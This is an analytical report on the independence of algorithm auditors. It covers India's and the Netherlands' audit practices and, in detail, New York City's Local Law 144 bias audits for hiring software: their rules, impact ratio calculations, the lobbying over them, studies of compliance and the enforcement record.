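India adopted random assignment of auditors in national rules in August 2025. The rules, from the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025), also require auditors to be certified and registered, and forbid them to audit a project for which they prepared the environmental plan. But the rules leave fees to later guidelines. They also list audits "upon assignment by the project proponent" among an auditor's tasks, so companies may still be able to choose the auditor for some audits.

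### From smokestacks to software

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other countries or industries. The problem they found probably carries over to software, since researchers have seen similar behaviour in car testing, credit ratings and supply chains. It is less clear whether the same remedies would work there.

A repeat measurement is useful only if two teams can measure the same thing. A second auditor could recalculate a hiring tool's impact ratio from the same applicant records, but two competent auditors might honestly disagree about whether a company's managers take safety seriously. When the researchers compared the two groups in Gujarat, the median gap between an audit and its repeat was 36 days. An AI company could update its product several times in that period, so it would have to keep a copy of the version that the first auditor tested.

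Random assignment works best when auditors are interchangeable, as in Gujarat, where they all followed the same routine. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on independent safety evaluations of the most capable AI models. The organisations that employ them specialise, so a lottery could send experts on deception to assess the risk of biological weapons. A lottery seems more practical for audits of hiring software, where the tests are simpler and more firms could learn to do them.

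Central payment would also leave auditors dependent on developers for access. Brundage and colleagues note that evaluators need a developer's cooperation to see its future models, which may discourage them from publishing damaging findings. An AI auditor therefore needs a guaranteed right of access as well as an independent source of income.

### A public auditor tests nine Dutch algorithms

Public audit offices do not depend on clients for business. The Netherlands Court of Audit, for example, examines the Dutch central government, and the agencies it checks cannot hire or replace it. In 2022 it tested nine algorithms that agencies were using to make or support decisions.

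The government had no basic requirements for algorithms, so the Netherlands Court of Audit had written its own framework for *Understanding algorithms*, a report published in January 2021. According to *Algoritmes getoetst* (Algemene Rekenkamer), the Court's full report on the nine algorithms, the criteria covered governance and accountability, the model and its data, privacy, IT management and ethics. The Court consulted many government organisations about the framework, which probably made it more practical but also gave audited parties a say in the standard.

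The Netherlands Court of Audit chose the algorithms itself, as it explains in *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022). It looked for a large effect on people or businesses, a high risk of irresponsible use, and a mix of simple and complex systems from different areas of government. The table draws on that report and on the Court's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022).

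| Organisation | What the algorithm did | Met all basic requirements? | Main problem reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver testing office | Helped decide whether people were medically fit to drive | Yes | None |
| Judicial collection agency | Matched traffic fines to vehicle registrations | Yes | None |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Checked that benefit payments were in order | Yes | None |
| Police | Predicted where and when incidents were likely | No | No check for bias |
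| Migration directorate | Checked whether a foreign national was already registered | No | No agreement with the supplier on who was responsible for what |
| Identity data office | Assessed the quality of passport photographs | No | Could not verify the supplier's software; no privacy assessment |
| Enterprise agency | Assessed requests for COVID-19 business support | No | Weak IT controls |
| Tax authority's benefits department | Assessed requests for housing benefit | No | Weak IT controls |
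| Social Insurance Bank | Assessed state pension applications | No | Weak IT controls |

Six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. An auditor with black-box access could not have detected this. The Court had deliberately looked for risky systems, so the failure rate of two in three is not an estimate for the whole government.

The Court's independence could not make an agency accept its findings. The Court made recommendations to ministers and parliament, and the effect of a failure depended on them. The state secretary for digitisation promptly promised to work with the agencies on the faults. But the Court called the responses of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying", because they seemed to conflict with the state secretary's intentions.

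Switching off a faulty algorithm is not always the best response either. The Netherlands Court of Audit observed that after the Social Insurance Bank stopped using one to assess applications for personal care budgets, staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

A few audits can cover systems that affect many people. The rules that the Court tested for housing benefit belong to a larger system that calculates €15.8 billion a year in benefits for 5.7 million households, according to the government's answers to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. But the government uses far more algorithms than the Court has tested individually. In a later round, the Court counted 433 AI systems that the government was using or had tried, according to DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024). The government had not properly assessed the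 risks of about half of them, and had listed only 5% in its public register of algorithms.

### Proposals for choosing and paying auditors

Raji and colleagues do not expect governments to have the staff to inspect AI systems any time soon. They want to make private auditors more independent instead, starting with an oversight board. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron scandal to supervise the auditors of listed companies. A board for AI could set audit standards, discipline auditors and forbid them to sell other services to the companies they audit. A regulator or an accreditation body could choose the auditor, and a central fund could pay.

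The board could also decide how long an auditor may stay with one company. Research on compulsory rotation gives mixed results, because a new auditor brings a fresh view but lacks the previous auditor's knowledge of the company. A platform that changes its own auditor, as X has for its yearly EU audit, could in principle be looking for a gentler one, but outsiders could infer nothing about the last report from a change made by lottery.

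Raji and colleagues also want a professional body to train and accredit auditors, including journalists and public interest groups as well as academics and firms. They prefer accreditation to government licences, which tend to reduce the number of practitioners and have had little measurable effect on the quality of accountants or dentists. A body that can withdraw accreditation would have some power over careless auditors, but Gujarat's auditors already held certificates they could lose, and many still filed false reports. Accreditation is unlikely to achieve much unless somebody regularly checks the auditors' work.

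Raji and colleagues propose creating a national system for reporting harm from algorithms and using the reports to choose which algorithms to audit. Complaints about nursing homes have predicted how the homes perform at later inspections, so complaints about software could be useful too. But many harms would go unreported. People in poorer and minority neighbourhoods are less likely to report problems with their streets, and a rejected job applicant may never learn that a program was involved. A regulator could reduce this bias by choosing some of the algorithms at random.

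Brundage and colleagues list other possible sources of money, including insurers, business customers, a fund run by a regulator and a levy on the industry. They recommend more research before choosing one. Insurers have a good reason to want accurate audits because they pay for the losses they cover, but they would have much less interest in discrimination against applicants who never sue.

### The objections

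Honest audits cost more than superficial ones, as the fees in Gujarat showed. Raji and colleagues cite an estimate that American listed companies spend an average of $2.2 million on complying with the financial reporting rules adopted after Enron. A similar expense could keep a small AI company out of the market. A levy based on revenue would help, as would limiting the most expensive audits to systems that could do serious harm.

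The shortage of experts is harder to solve. If a law suddenly required thousands of audits, large accounting firms would be well placed to do them. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) warn in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* that such firms may reduce ambitious methods to standard procedures and spread the work among subcontractors on tight deadlines. Firms that sell many other services could also bring back the conflict of interest that a central fund is meant to remove.

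Trade secrets are a weaker objection. Raji and colleagues surveyed 13 audit systems in other industries and found that all of them gave auditors some confidential information. An AI company can let auditors test a model through a controlled interface without giving them a copy. An accreditation body can expel auditors who sell what they learn to a competitor.

Public bodies can be slow, and even independent ones may not test for the right problems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested face recognition for years before it measured differences between racial groups, which it did only after *Gender Shades* was published. The Dutch Court took 16 months to get from its framework to results on nine algorithms. A regulator could avoid some of this delay by having private auditors run the tests, while the regulator assigns the auditors, sets their fees and repeats a sample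 of their work.

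## New York City's hiring law: what the bias audit must contain

New York City requires employers to get a yearly bias audit of some of their hiring software, but lets them or the software's vendor choose and pay the auditor. This requirement comes from the New York City Council's *NYC Local Law 144* (2021). The council left the details to the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which settled them in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) after two drafts and two rounds of public comment. Those details determine which tools need an audit and which kinds of bias the auditor can find.

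### Which tools need an audit

The law covers programs that use machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to produce a "simplified output" about a person, such as a score, a category or a recommendation. It applies when an employer uses such a program to screen job applicants or staff seeking promotion, and uses the output to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Spam filters and spreadsheets are normally exempt.

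DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers for employers, explains that the law applies to jobs based at least partly in a New York City office, remote jobs attached to one, and employment agencies in the city. The law does not apply to software that searches a bank of CVs for people to invite to apply, because those people are not yet applicants. The employer or agency, not the vendor, must make sure that an audit exists.

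The council did not define "substantially assist". Under DCWP's final rule, a tool meets that test only if the employer does one of three things:

- relies on the tool's output alone;
- gives the output more weight than any other single criterion;
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, including by a person.

The second test produces odd results. An employer needs an audit if a score counts for 20% of a decision and eight other factors count for 10% each, but not if the score counts for 49% and an interview for 51%. The New York Civil Liberties Union pointed out that an employer could give two tools equal weight and not need an audit of either. DCWP's *Comments Received by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* (2023) includes this objection and another from Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, that very few organisations measure these weights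 at all.

Suppose a recruiter reads only the 50 CVs that a program ranks highest out of 1,000. For the other 950 applicants, the ranking is the only thing anyone considers, so the employer should need an audit under the first test, even though interviews may matter most for the top 50. DCWP's final rule supports this reading, since one of its examples requires an audit of a tool that only screens CVs at an early stage. But the employer is the first to decide whether the law applies, and an outsider would have trouble proving how much a score counted.

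### Publication, notice and fines

An employer may not use a covered tool if its last audit is more than a year old. The employer must post the audit's date, a summary of the results and the date it began using the tool on the employment section of its website. The summary must include the source of the data, as well as the number of applicants, the rates and the impact ratios for each category. It must also include the number of people the auditor left out because their race or sex was unknown.

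An employer must give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice that it will use such a tool, and of the qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess. NYU Langone Health, a hospital system that had received 368,536 applications in a year, complained in the comments on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2022) that the wait would prolong staff shortages. DCWP later confirmed that a general notice on an employer's website is enough. Once it has been up for ten business days, the employer can screen people for new vacancies immediately. This removes the delay, but applicants may never see the notice unless they look for it.

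The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process or an accommodation. The employer does not have to provide the alternative, although other laws may require the employer to accommodate a disability. One commenter, Mike Fetzer, reasonably asked why an employer should explain how to request an alternative it does not have to offer.

The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, so using an unaudited tool for 30 days could cost up to $44,000. Failing to notify a candidate is a further violation. DCWP began enforcing the law in July 2023, six months after it took effect.

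### What lobbying changed

DCWP published the first draft of the rules in September in its *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* (2022). A second notice with the same title (2022) followed in December. The table shows the main changes.

| Subject | First draft, September 2022 | Second draft, December 2022 | Final rule, April 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on other conclusions | Output overrules or modifies them | Output overrules them | As in December |
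| Auditor | Anyone not involved in using or developing the tool | No job with, or financial interest in, the employer or vendor | As in December |
| Measure for tools that give scores | Group's average score | Share of group above the median | As in December |
| Published figures | Rates and ratios | Source of the data added | Numbers of applicants and of unknowns added |

Business groups got some of what they wanted. BSA, which represents software companies, welcomed the removal of "or modify". The Center for Democracy and Technology called the change "a loophole that could swallow the law", because an employer could call a score a recommendation even if staff rubber-stamped it. BABL AI told DCWP that tools rarely met any of the three tests. As an auditing firm, it stood to gain from a broader law, but the research institute Data & Society reached a similar conclusion in its *Response to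 New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*. Data & Society suspected that most applicants scored by an algorithm would have no protection.

A coalition of civil rights and community groups blamed business lobbying for the narrow definition. The timing is consistent with that, but the record does not show whose comments persuaded DCWP, which said only that it wanted the definition to be "focused". DCWP also refused some requests from business, including the US Chamber of Commerce's request to keep only the first of the three tests, which would have exempted nearly any employer that also considered other factors.

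Businesses also lost the argument over who could audit. The first draft would have let a vendor's own staff audit a tool if they had not helped to build or use it. After DCWP ruled this out, the Chamber, BSA, the payroll company ADP and the Partnership for New York City, an employers' group, asked DCWP to allow it again. They argued that AI auditing had no agreed standards and that a company's own experts understood its systems best. BSA added that AI auditors had no professional body to train or govern them. These were real problems in early 2023, but an auditor on the vendor's salary depends on it even more than the auditors in Gujarat depended on the factories.

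BSA and the Chamber also wanted employers to publish a general statement on adverse impact instead of the figures. BSA warned that publishing low selection rates for a group might discourage its members from applying. DCWP kept the figures and added the number of applicants, which shows how many people each ratio covers. BABL AI and the Center for Democracy and Technology had requested that addition.

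### Who counts as independent

An auditor must be "capable of exercising objective and impartial judgment". Anyone who has been involved in using, developing or distributing the tool is disqualified. During the audit, the auditor may not work for the employer or vendor, or have a direct or material indirect financial interest in either.

The rule does not mention the fee for the audit itself, and DCWP confirms that a vendor may hire an independent auditor for its own tool. The Partnership for New York City asked whether an employer's existing consultant could qualify, and whether the same auditor could do the audit every year. DCWP left the definition unchanged in the final rule, so neither answer is clear from the text.

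New York does not certify auditors or require employers to rotate them, both of which Gujarat did even before its experiment. DCWP does not keep a list of approved auditors, assign auditors, or recheck a sample of their calculations. The rule prevents the most obvious conflicts of interest, but auditors still have an incentive to please clients who might rehire them.

### How to calculate the ratios

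If a tool selects people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and divides it by the highest group's selection rate to get the impact ratio. If a tool sorts people into categories, such as leadership styles, the auditor makes the same calculation for each category.

The auditor must do this separately for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. Suppose 100 people from each of four groups apply for a job, and the tool selects 60 White men, 50 White women, 50 Black men and 44 Black women.

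| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All men | 200 | 110 | 55% | 1.00 |
| All women | 200 | 94 | 47% | 0.85 |
| All White applicants | 200 | 110 | 55% | 1.00 |
| All Black applicants | 200 | 94 | 47% | 0.85 |
| White men | 100 | 60 | 60% | 1.00 |
| White women | 100 | 50 | 50% | 0.83 |
| Black men | 100 | 50 | 50% | 0.83 |
| Black women | 100 | 44 | 44% | 0.73 |

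The ratio is 0.85 for both sex and race, but 0.73 for Black women, because the auditor compares them with White men instead of with all men or all White applicants. The auditors of pymetrics had agreed not to examine such combinations of sex and race. BSA asked DCWP to drop the combinations from the audit requirements because federal regulators did not require them, but DCWP refused.

Combining race and sex also produces very small groups, whose ratios are unstable. In one of DCWP's examples, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90. The final rule therefore lets an auditor leave out the ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. The summary must justify the omission and still give the number of applicants in the category and their rate.

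A minimum number of people would have been a better way than a percentage to identify groups too small for a reliable result. Another of DCWP's examples has 168 applicants, including four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander women. They are 2.4% of the total, which is above the 2% cutoff, so the auditor has to publish a ratio for them. In an audit of 100,000 people, the auditor could omit a group of 1,900, even though that is enough people for a reliable result.

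### Whose applicants the auditor counts

The auditor must normally use records of real applicants, which can come from several employers that use the same tool. An employer can rely on an audit of pooled records if it contributed its own or has never used the tool. Pooling saves small companies the cost of separate audits, but it can hide a problem at one employer or in one occupation.

For example, suppose 900 men and 900 women apply for nursing jobs, and a tool selects half of each group. Another 100 men and 100 women apply for engineering jobs, and it selects 50 men but only 20 women. Across both jobs, the selection rate is 50% for men and 47% for women, a ratio of 0.94. For engineering alone, the ratio is 0.40. Liz O'Sullivan of Parity, an auditing company, warned about this kind of masking in comments to DCWP. The rule still does not require the auditor to separate the occupations.

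Many vendors do not know applicants' race or sex, and DCWP does not let auditors use software to guess them. When there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data instead, but DCWP has set no requirements for that data and no threshold for significance. The summary must explain how the auditor obtained the data, and readers must judge whether it resembles the real applicants.

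### The law sets no pass mark

The city set no minimum ratio and did not adopt the four-fifths rule from federal guidance on employee selection, which a ratio of 0.73 would fail. DCWP tells employers that Local Law 144 does not require "any specific actions based on the results of a bias audit". In DCWP's example of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", the ratio for Asian women is 0.33. An employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool without breaking this law.

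An employer that complies with Local Law 144 might still be breaking city, state or federal laws against discrimination, and applicants keep their right to sue. A very low impact ratio could therefore give a rejected applicant useful evidence. It would not prove discrimination by itself, because the applicants in one group might have been better qualified for that job.

Using 0.8 as a strict pass mark can mislead, as shown by two examples that Fred Oswald, a psychologist at Rice University, gave DCWP. Selecting 1.5% of one group and 2% of another gives a ratio of 0.75, which fails the four-fifths rule although the gap is only half a percentage point. Selecting 76% of one group and 95% of another gives exactly 0.8, which passes although the gap is 19 points and members of the less successful group are almost five times as likely to be rejected. A regulator could avoid these anomalies by considering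 the ratio together with the gap and the number of applicants.

The law sets no threshold, so the auditor does not have to reach an opinion. By Lam and colleagues' definition, the bias audit is closer to a required measurement than to an audit.

### How the median can hide a gap

Some tools give every applicant a score but leave the selection to the employer. For these, the auditor finds the median score of all the applicants. A group's scoring rate is the share of its members who score above that median, and its impact ratio is its scoring rate divided by the highest scoring rate of any group.

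The first draft compared average scores instead, which made the result depend on the scale. If two groups average 40 and 50 points, the ratio is 0.8. Adding 50 points to everyone's score raises the ratio to 0.9, although nobody's place in the ranking has changed. TruEra, which makes software for testing AI models, had recommended the median, which solves this problem but checks for bias at only one point in the ranking.

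Suppose two groups of 100 people apply, and 50 from each score above the median. Both scoring rates are 50%, so the published ratio is 1.0. But the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, 18 from the first group and two from the second. At that cutoff the selection rates are 18% and 2%, and the ratio is 0.11.

The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology told DCWP that the median method does not appear in authoritative texts on adverse impact and does not account for the cutoff an employer uses. Credo AI proposed calculating the ratio at the 50th, 75th, 90th and 95th percentiles, which would take little extra work because the auditor already has the scores. DCWP kept the median as the only threshold.

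The problem also occurs in real data. In *Local Law 144* (2023), Filippi, Zannone and colleagues studied ten models that a recruitment company had used to score candidates from 0 to 100, with a cutoff at 50. Using race and sex data for 77,460 candidates, they compared the median method with the company's real cutoff in 20 cases. In four of them, the two methods gave different results on whether some group's ratio fell below 0.8. The median method missed a low ratio in three of these cases and wrongly showed one in the fourth. One model gave candidates of two or more races a ratio of 0.85 at the median but 0.75 at the real cutoff.

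Filippi and colleagues, who work for Holistic AI, suggest two measures that cover the whole ranking. The first is the average impact ratio over every possible cutoff, and the second is the share of cutoffs at which the ratio is at least 0.8. That share was 65% for the same group of candidates. They accept that if an employer has a fixed cutoff, the auditor should use it. Their broader measures, or Credo AI's four percentiles, are more useful when many employers use the same scores in different ways.

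### What the audit leaves out

The council required the audit to "include but not be limited to" testing by race, ethnicity and sex, so DCWP could have asked for more. The New York Civil Liberties Union complained that the rule ignored age and disability. Testing for more groups would require the auditor to know who belongs to each one, and the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, warned DCWP that applicants may not want to disclose a disability, their religion or their sexual orientation. An auditor could still check, without calculating a ratio, whether a test is accessible to disabled people.

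Like the pymetrics audit, the city's audit does not check whether a tool can identify good workers. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, told DCWP about Crystal, a program that infers personality from a CV. Her team found that it often produced different profiles for the same CV submitted as a PDF and as plain text.

Finally, the required calculation does not separate the tool's effect from the recruiter's. Credo AI described a tool with an impact ratio of 0.81, followed by human decisions with the same ratio. Each stage would pass the four-fifths rule, but the whole process would fail with a ratio of 0.66. Conversely, O'Sullivan noted that a hiring manager who is careful about diversity could cancel out the algorithm's bias, so an auditor who counted the people the manager moved forward would not detect it.

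### The case for a simple calculation

Many of these omissions make the requirement simple enough for thousands of employers to meet. A study of whether a tool predicts job performance would take longer, cost more and depend much more on the auditor's judgement. ADP called the minimum requirements in the first draft "clear and achievable", and said companies could do more sophisticated analyses if customers wanted them. The Freelancers Union wanted the law to cover more tools, but still praised DCWP for basing the audit on the established idea of disparate impact.

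A simple ratio is also easier for a regulator to recalculate. Applicants and journalists can compare the published figures, but they need to know that a ratio of 1.0 at the median may be a poor indicator of who gets an interview.

These are good arguments for simple arithmetic, but not for the narrow definition of a covered tool. An impact ratio is no harder to calculate when a score counts for 49% of a decision than when it counts for 51%. DCWP could have kept the calculation, added a few more cutoffs, and required it for every tool that scores or selects applicants.

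## New York City's hiring law: what employers, auditors and the city did

Few employers have published the bias audit that Local Law 144 requires. Outsiders can't tell how many of the others broke the law, because each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its software. Many of the published audits had serious gaps, yet DCWP, the city department that enforces the law, found almost nothing wrong with them.

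### A search of 391 employers' websites

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues asked 155 Cornell University students to act as job seekers in October and November 2023, about four months after enforcement began. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, looking for a bias audit and the notice telling applicants about the hiring tool. Most of the employers had recently hired Cornell graduates, so the results may not apply to shops, restaurants or warehouses.

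| Employers | Number searched | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With job openings in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without openings there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. The students did not apply for any jobs, so they would have missed notices that employers emailed to applicants. They also had trouble recognising the right documents among privacy policies, diversity statements and financial reports. Of the documents they thought might be bias audits, only 31% were.

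Wright and colleagues do not conclude that 95% of these employers broke the law. An employer without a visible audit may not use a hiring tool at all, or may have decided, rightly or wrongly, that the law doesn't cover its tool. It may never have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have an audit it prefers to keep private, or one it posted where the students did not look. An employer without a visible notice may have sent it by mail or email.

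Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases in which outsiders cannot tell whether a missing document is a violation. As the regulator, DCWP could learn more than the public by asking an employer what software it uses and how much weight recruiters give to the score.

Twenty-six employers answered the researchers' questions. Twenty-three said that the law did not apply to them, and two supplied audits that the students had missed. The last said that it used such tools elsewhere but chose not to use them for jobs in New York City. Another employer published an audit with a long disclaimer, in which it argued that the law did not cover its tool.

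The number of published audits grew slowly. In September 2024, Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* cited a public tracker that listed 25 companies.

### What the auditors said

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 people who had worked on these audits or knew the law well. Many described struggling to get data. The law places its duties on employers, but the software vendor often holds the records an auditor needs. One auditor had to be "kind of aggressive with the vendor" to get them, and others ran into confidentiality agreements between the vendor and the employer.

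Auditors who got the data had a lot of freedom in how they used it. Cen and Alur point out that the city's rules let the auditor decide how to gain access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An auditor may leave out records from certain periods, as long as the published summary discloses this. One interviewee told Groves and colleagues that an auditor acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results".

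Some practices broke the rules. Auditors said that people in the business still guessed applicants' race and sex from their names, which DCWP prohibits. One client had no data on sex and assumed that half its applicants were women, because about half the American population is. Some employers had another department do their audits, although the rules disqualify an employer's own staff.

The interviewees also disagreed about what an independent auditor may do. Some advised clients on how to fix their data or reduce bias, and one said working closely with a client made the later audit better. Others thought anyone who gave such advice could no longer judge the result. American law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit, but Local Law 144 has no similar rule.

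Most of these witnesses have a financial interest in a stricter law because they sell audits or related services. Some of the researchers had also submitted comments on the city's rules. But the witnesses' stories about invented data and hand-picked records are easier to believe because they reflect badly on the auditors' own trade.

The interviewees also saw some benefits. Several said the law had led clients to document their AI systems, and one said staff had realized they could have a say in how the company used AI. Another compared the law to the first pancake, which is usually the worst but makes the later ones better.

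### The 116 audits that researchers found

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues tried to collect every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They checked careers pages, job advertisements and privacy policies, compared their list with other researchers' lists, and ran keyword searches. When they found one audit on an auditor's website, they looked there for others. The work took six people hundreds of hours.

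They found 44 reports from 31 organisations, covering 116 audits. They counted the results for each combination of tool and job type as one audit, so a single report could contain several. The reports covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies. An industry report had found that more than 98% of those companies used software to manage job applications, though not all such software scores or ranks people.

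Audits were also hard to preserve. Some employers overwrote old audits by posting new ones at the same web address. One report disappeared before the researchers had saved a proper copy, so they had to drop it from the study.

Three quarters of the reports used records of real applicants, while 16% used test data. In the rest, the source of the data was unclear. At least one audit used applicant scores from a random number generator as its test data. Random scores give large groups impact ratios close to 1, whatever the real tool does. Another audit used test data in which every group had the same selection rate.

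Real records could also be uninformative, because the law lets an employer rely on data pooled from several employers. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted audits of HireVue tools that seemed to include results from the same analyses. Gerchick and colleagues call such repeated results "silent duplicates". All the duplicates they found came from one auditor, DCI Consulting Group. Pooling may explain them, but an applicant to JetBlue could not tell how much of the data came from JetBlue.

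In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, the cutoff in the four-fifths rule. All the low ratios were for racial groups or combinations of race and sex, and none were for sex alone.

Wright and colleagues report a lower figure, partly because they counted individual ratios rather than whole audits. Nine of the 386 ratios in their sample, or 2.3%, were below 0.8, and a full audit contains about 20 ratios. If each ratio independently had that chance of being low, about 38% of audits would contain at least one low ratio. The two studies also covered different periods, so the remaining difference is not very surprising.

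No ratio should exceed 1 under the city's formula, but 54% of the audits contained at least one that did, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could be used for comparison.

Wright and colleagues found that auditors had omitted 20% of the ratios because the group made up less than 2% of the data. Most of the omitted ratios were for Indigenous groups. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), by Galdon Clavell and González Sendino of the auditing firm Eticas, gives the example of New York City, where women of two or more races make up 1.8% of the population and men of two or more races 1.6%. An auditor whose data matched the city's population could leave out both ratios, although the two groups together number about 235,000 people.

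Companies sometimes described weak evidence in confident terms. One audit based entirely on test data came with a dashboard that marked every result green. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked data on the race or sex of the vast majority of applicants. The city had set no pass mark, so auditors could set their own.

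### How much missing data can hide

In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. In several audits, these applicants outnumbered those whose details were known. Auditors leave applicants with unknown details out of the ratios.

Suppose a tool selects 100 of 200 applicants from group A and 45 of 100 from group B. The selection rates are 50% and 45%, so B's impact ratio is 0.90. Another 50 applicants did not state their group. Gerchick and colleagues calculate how far B's rate could move if all of them belonged to B:

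selected ÷ (applicants + unknown) ≤ true rate ≤ (selected + unknown) ÷ (applicants + unknown)

At worst, the tool rejected all 50. B's rate would then be 45 out of 150, or 30%, and its ratio would be 0.60. At best, the tool selected all 50, and B's rate would be 95 out of 150, or 63.3%, which is 1.27 times A's rate. B would then be the most selected group, so the city's formula would give B a ratio of 1 and A a ratio of 0.79, which puts A below four-fifths instead of B.

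Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the audits that disclosed the number of unknowns and found that 70% of the ratios could fall below 0.8. This is a worst-case figure, because the calculation treats each group in turn as if it contained every unknown applicant and assumes the tool rejected them all.

When the researchers made the milder assumption that the unknown applicants were divided among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the share of ratios that could fall below 0.8 dropped to 28%. In the example, B makes up a third of the known applicants, so about 17 of the 50 unknowns would belong to it, and its ratio could lie between 0.77 and 1.06. This assumption may also be too optimistic if people who expect discrimination are less willing to state their race.

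Auditors could narrow the range without asking applicants for more information. The tool has already scored or selected the people whose group is unknown, and Gerchick and colleagues recommend publishing those results too. If the tool had selected 24 of the 50, the worst case for B would be that all 26 rejected applicants were in B and none of the selected ones were. With A's rate unchanged, B's ratio would then be 0.71 instead of 0.60. The best case would fall from 1.27 to 1.11.

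### The state audits the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local government, reported on DCWP's first two years of enforcement. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called the system "ineffective". DCWP had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same group.

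The fullest account is Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI, the auditor responsible for the silent duplicates, so they have an interest in how the public sees these audits. They say the possible violations concerned audit quality, auditor independence, the data and methods, and how employers had posted the results. The Comptroller did not establish that any of these was an actual violation.

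DCWP took the 32 companies from lists of employers with published audits that researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled. Its review therefore covered companies that had at least tried to comply, and could not catch employers that had published nothing. DCWP could also use a formal workbook for such reviews and consult the city's technology office, but DLA Piper reports that it did neither when it judged possible violations.

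Otherwise DCWP mostly waited for complaints. On its page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, it invites people to report an employer that used a tool without the required audit. The Comptroller's staff tested the telephone route by calling 311, the city's general help line, and 75% of their calls never reached DCWP. A 311 operator told one caller to complain to the employer. Complaints were extremely rare, and Timko and Schmidt report that DCWP had not tried to find out why.

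DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to train its staff, track complaints, check whether employers renewed their audits each year, and consult the technology office. But it declined to study why so few people complained, to set up a process for finding violations that no one had complained about, or to investigate all the possible violations the Comptroller had found.

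The claim about resources is plausible, since reviewing an audit properly takes expertise and time. The claim about evidence is much weaker, because DCWP had hardly looked beyond the employers that published audits, and most test callers could not reach it. DCWP would therefore have seen little evidence of violations whether they were common or rare.

### A tougher regulator in 2026

Soon afterwards, Mayor Zohran Mamdani appointed Sam Levine, who had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, as DCWP commissioner. In April 2026, Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) advised companies to reassess how they complied with the city's rules.

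DCWP had more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division by November, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. Law firms have a commercial reason to warn clients about enforcement, but *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026), in the local newspaper The Chief, similarly reports that Levine's plan for regulating AI emphasises enforcing existing city laws.

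The new division could help with the hiring law, because checking the published ratios is largely data analysis. But the clearest signs of action so far concern prices and subscriptions. It is unclear whether DCWP has fined any employer under Local Law 144.

### Why compliance was so poor

The narrow definition of a covered tool probably explains many of the missing audits. Of the 26 employers that answered Wright and colleagues, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and some were surely right. But the employer alone judges how much weight it gives a score, and a rejected applicant has no formal way to challenge that judgement.

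Gerchick and colleagues found 25 audit reports from 2023 but could find a 2024 successor for only 13, although the law requires a new audit every year. The definition cannot explain this gap, because these employers had already published an audit. Some may have stopped using their tools, and others may have published after the search ended or somewhere the researchers missed. Still, the fact that almost half the successors were missing suggests that many employers did not expect anyone to check. The 17 possible violations that the Comptroller found were also at companies that had published audits.

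Fear of lawsuits gives employers another reason not to publish their ratios. A rejected applicant or a federal agency could use a low published ratio as evidence of discrimination. Wright and colleagues calculate that a fine of $1,500 a day would total at most $547,500 a year. An employer that saw a 1% chance of paying that maximum would expect to lose about $5,500. By comparison, iTutorGroup, a tutoring company, paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle a federal case over software that rejected older applicants.

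Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues know of an employer that took down a report showing two ratios below 0.8, though it may have done so because it stopped using the tool. If employers tend to hide bad results, the published audits make hiring software look fairer than it is.

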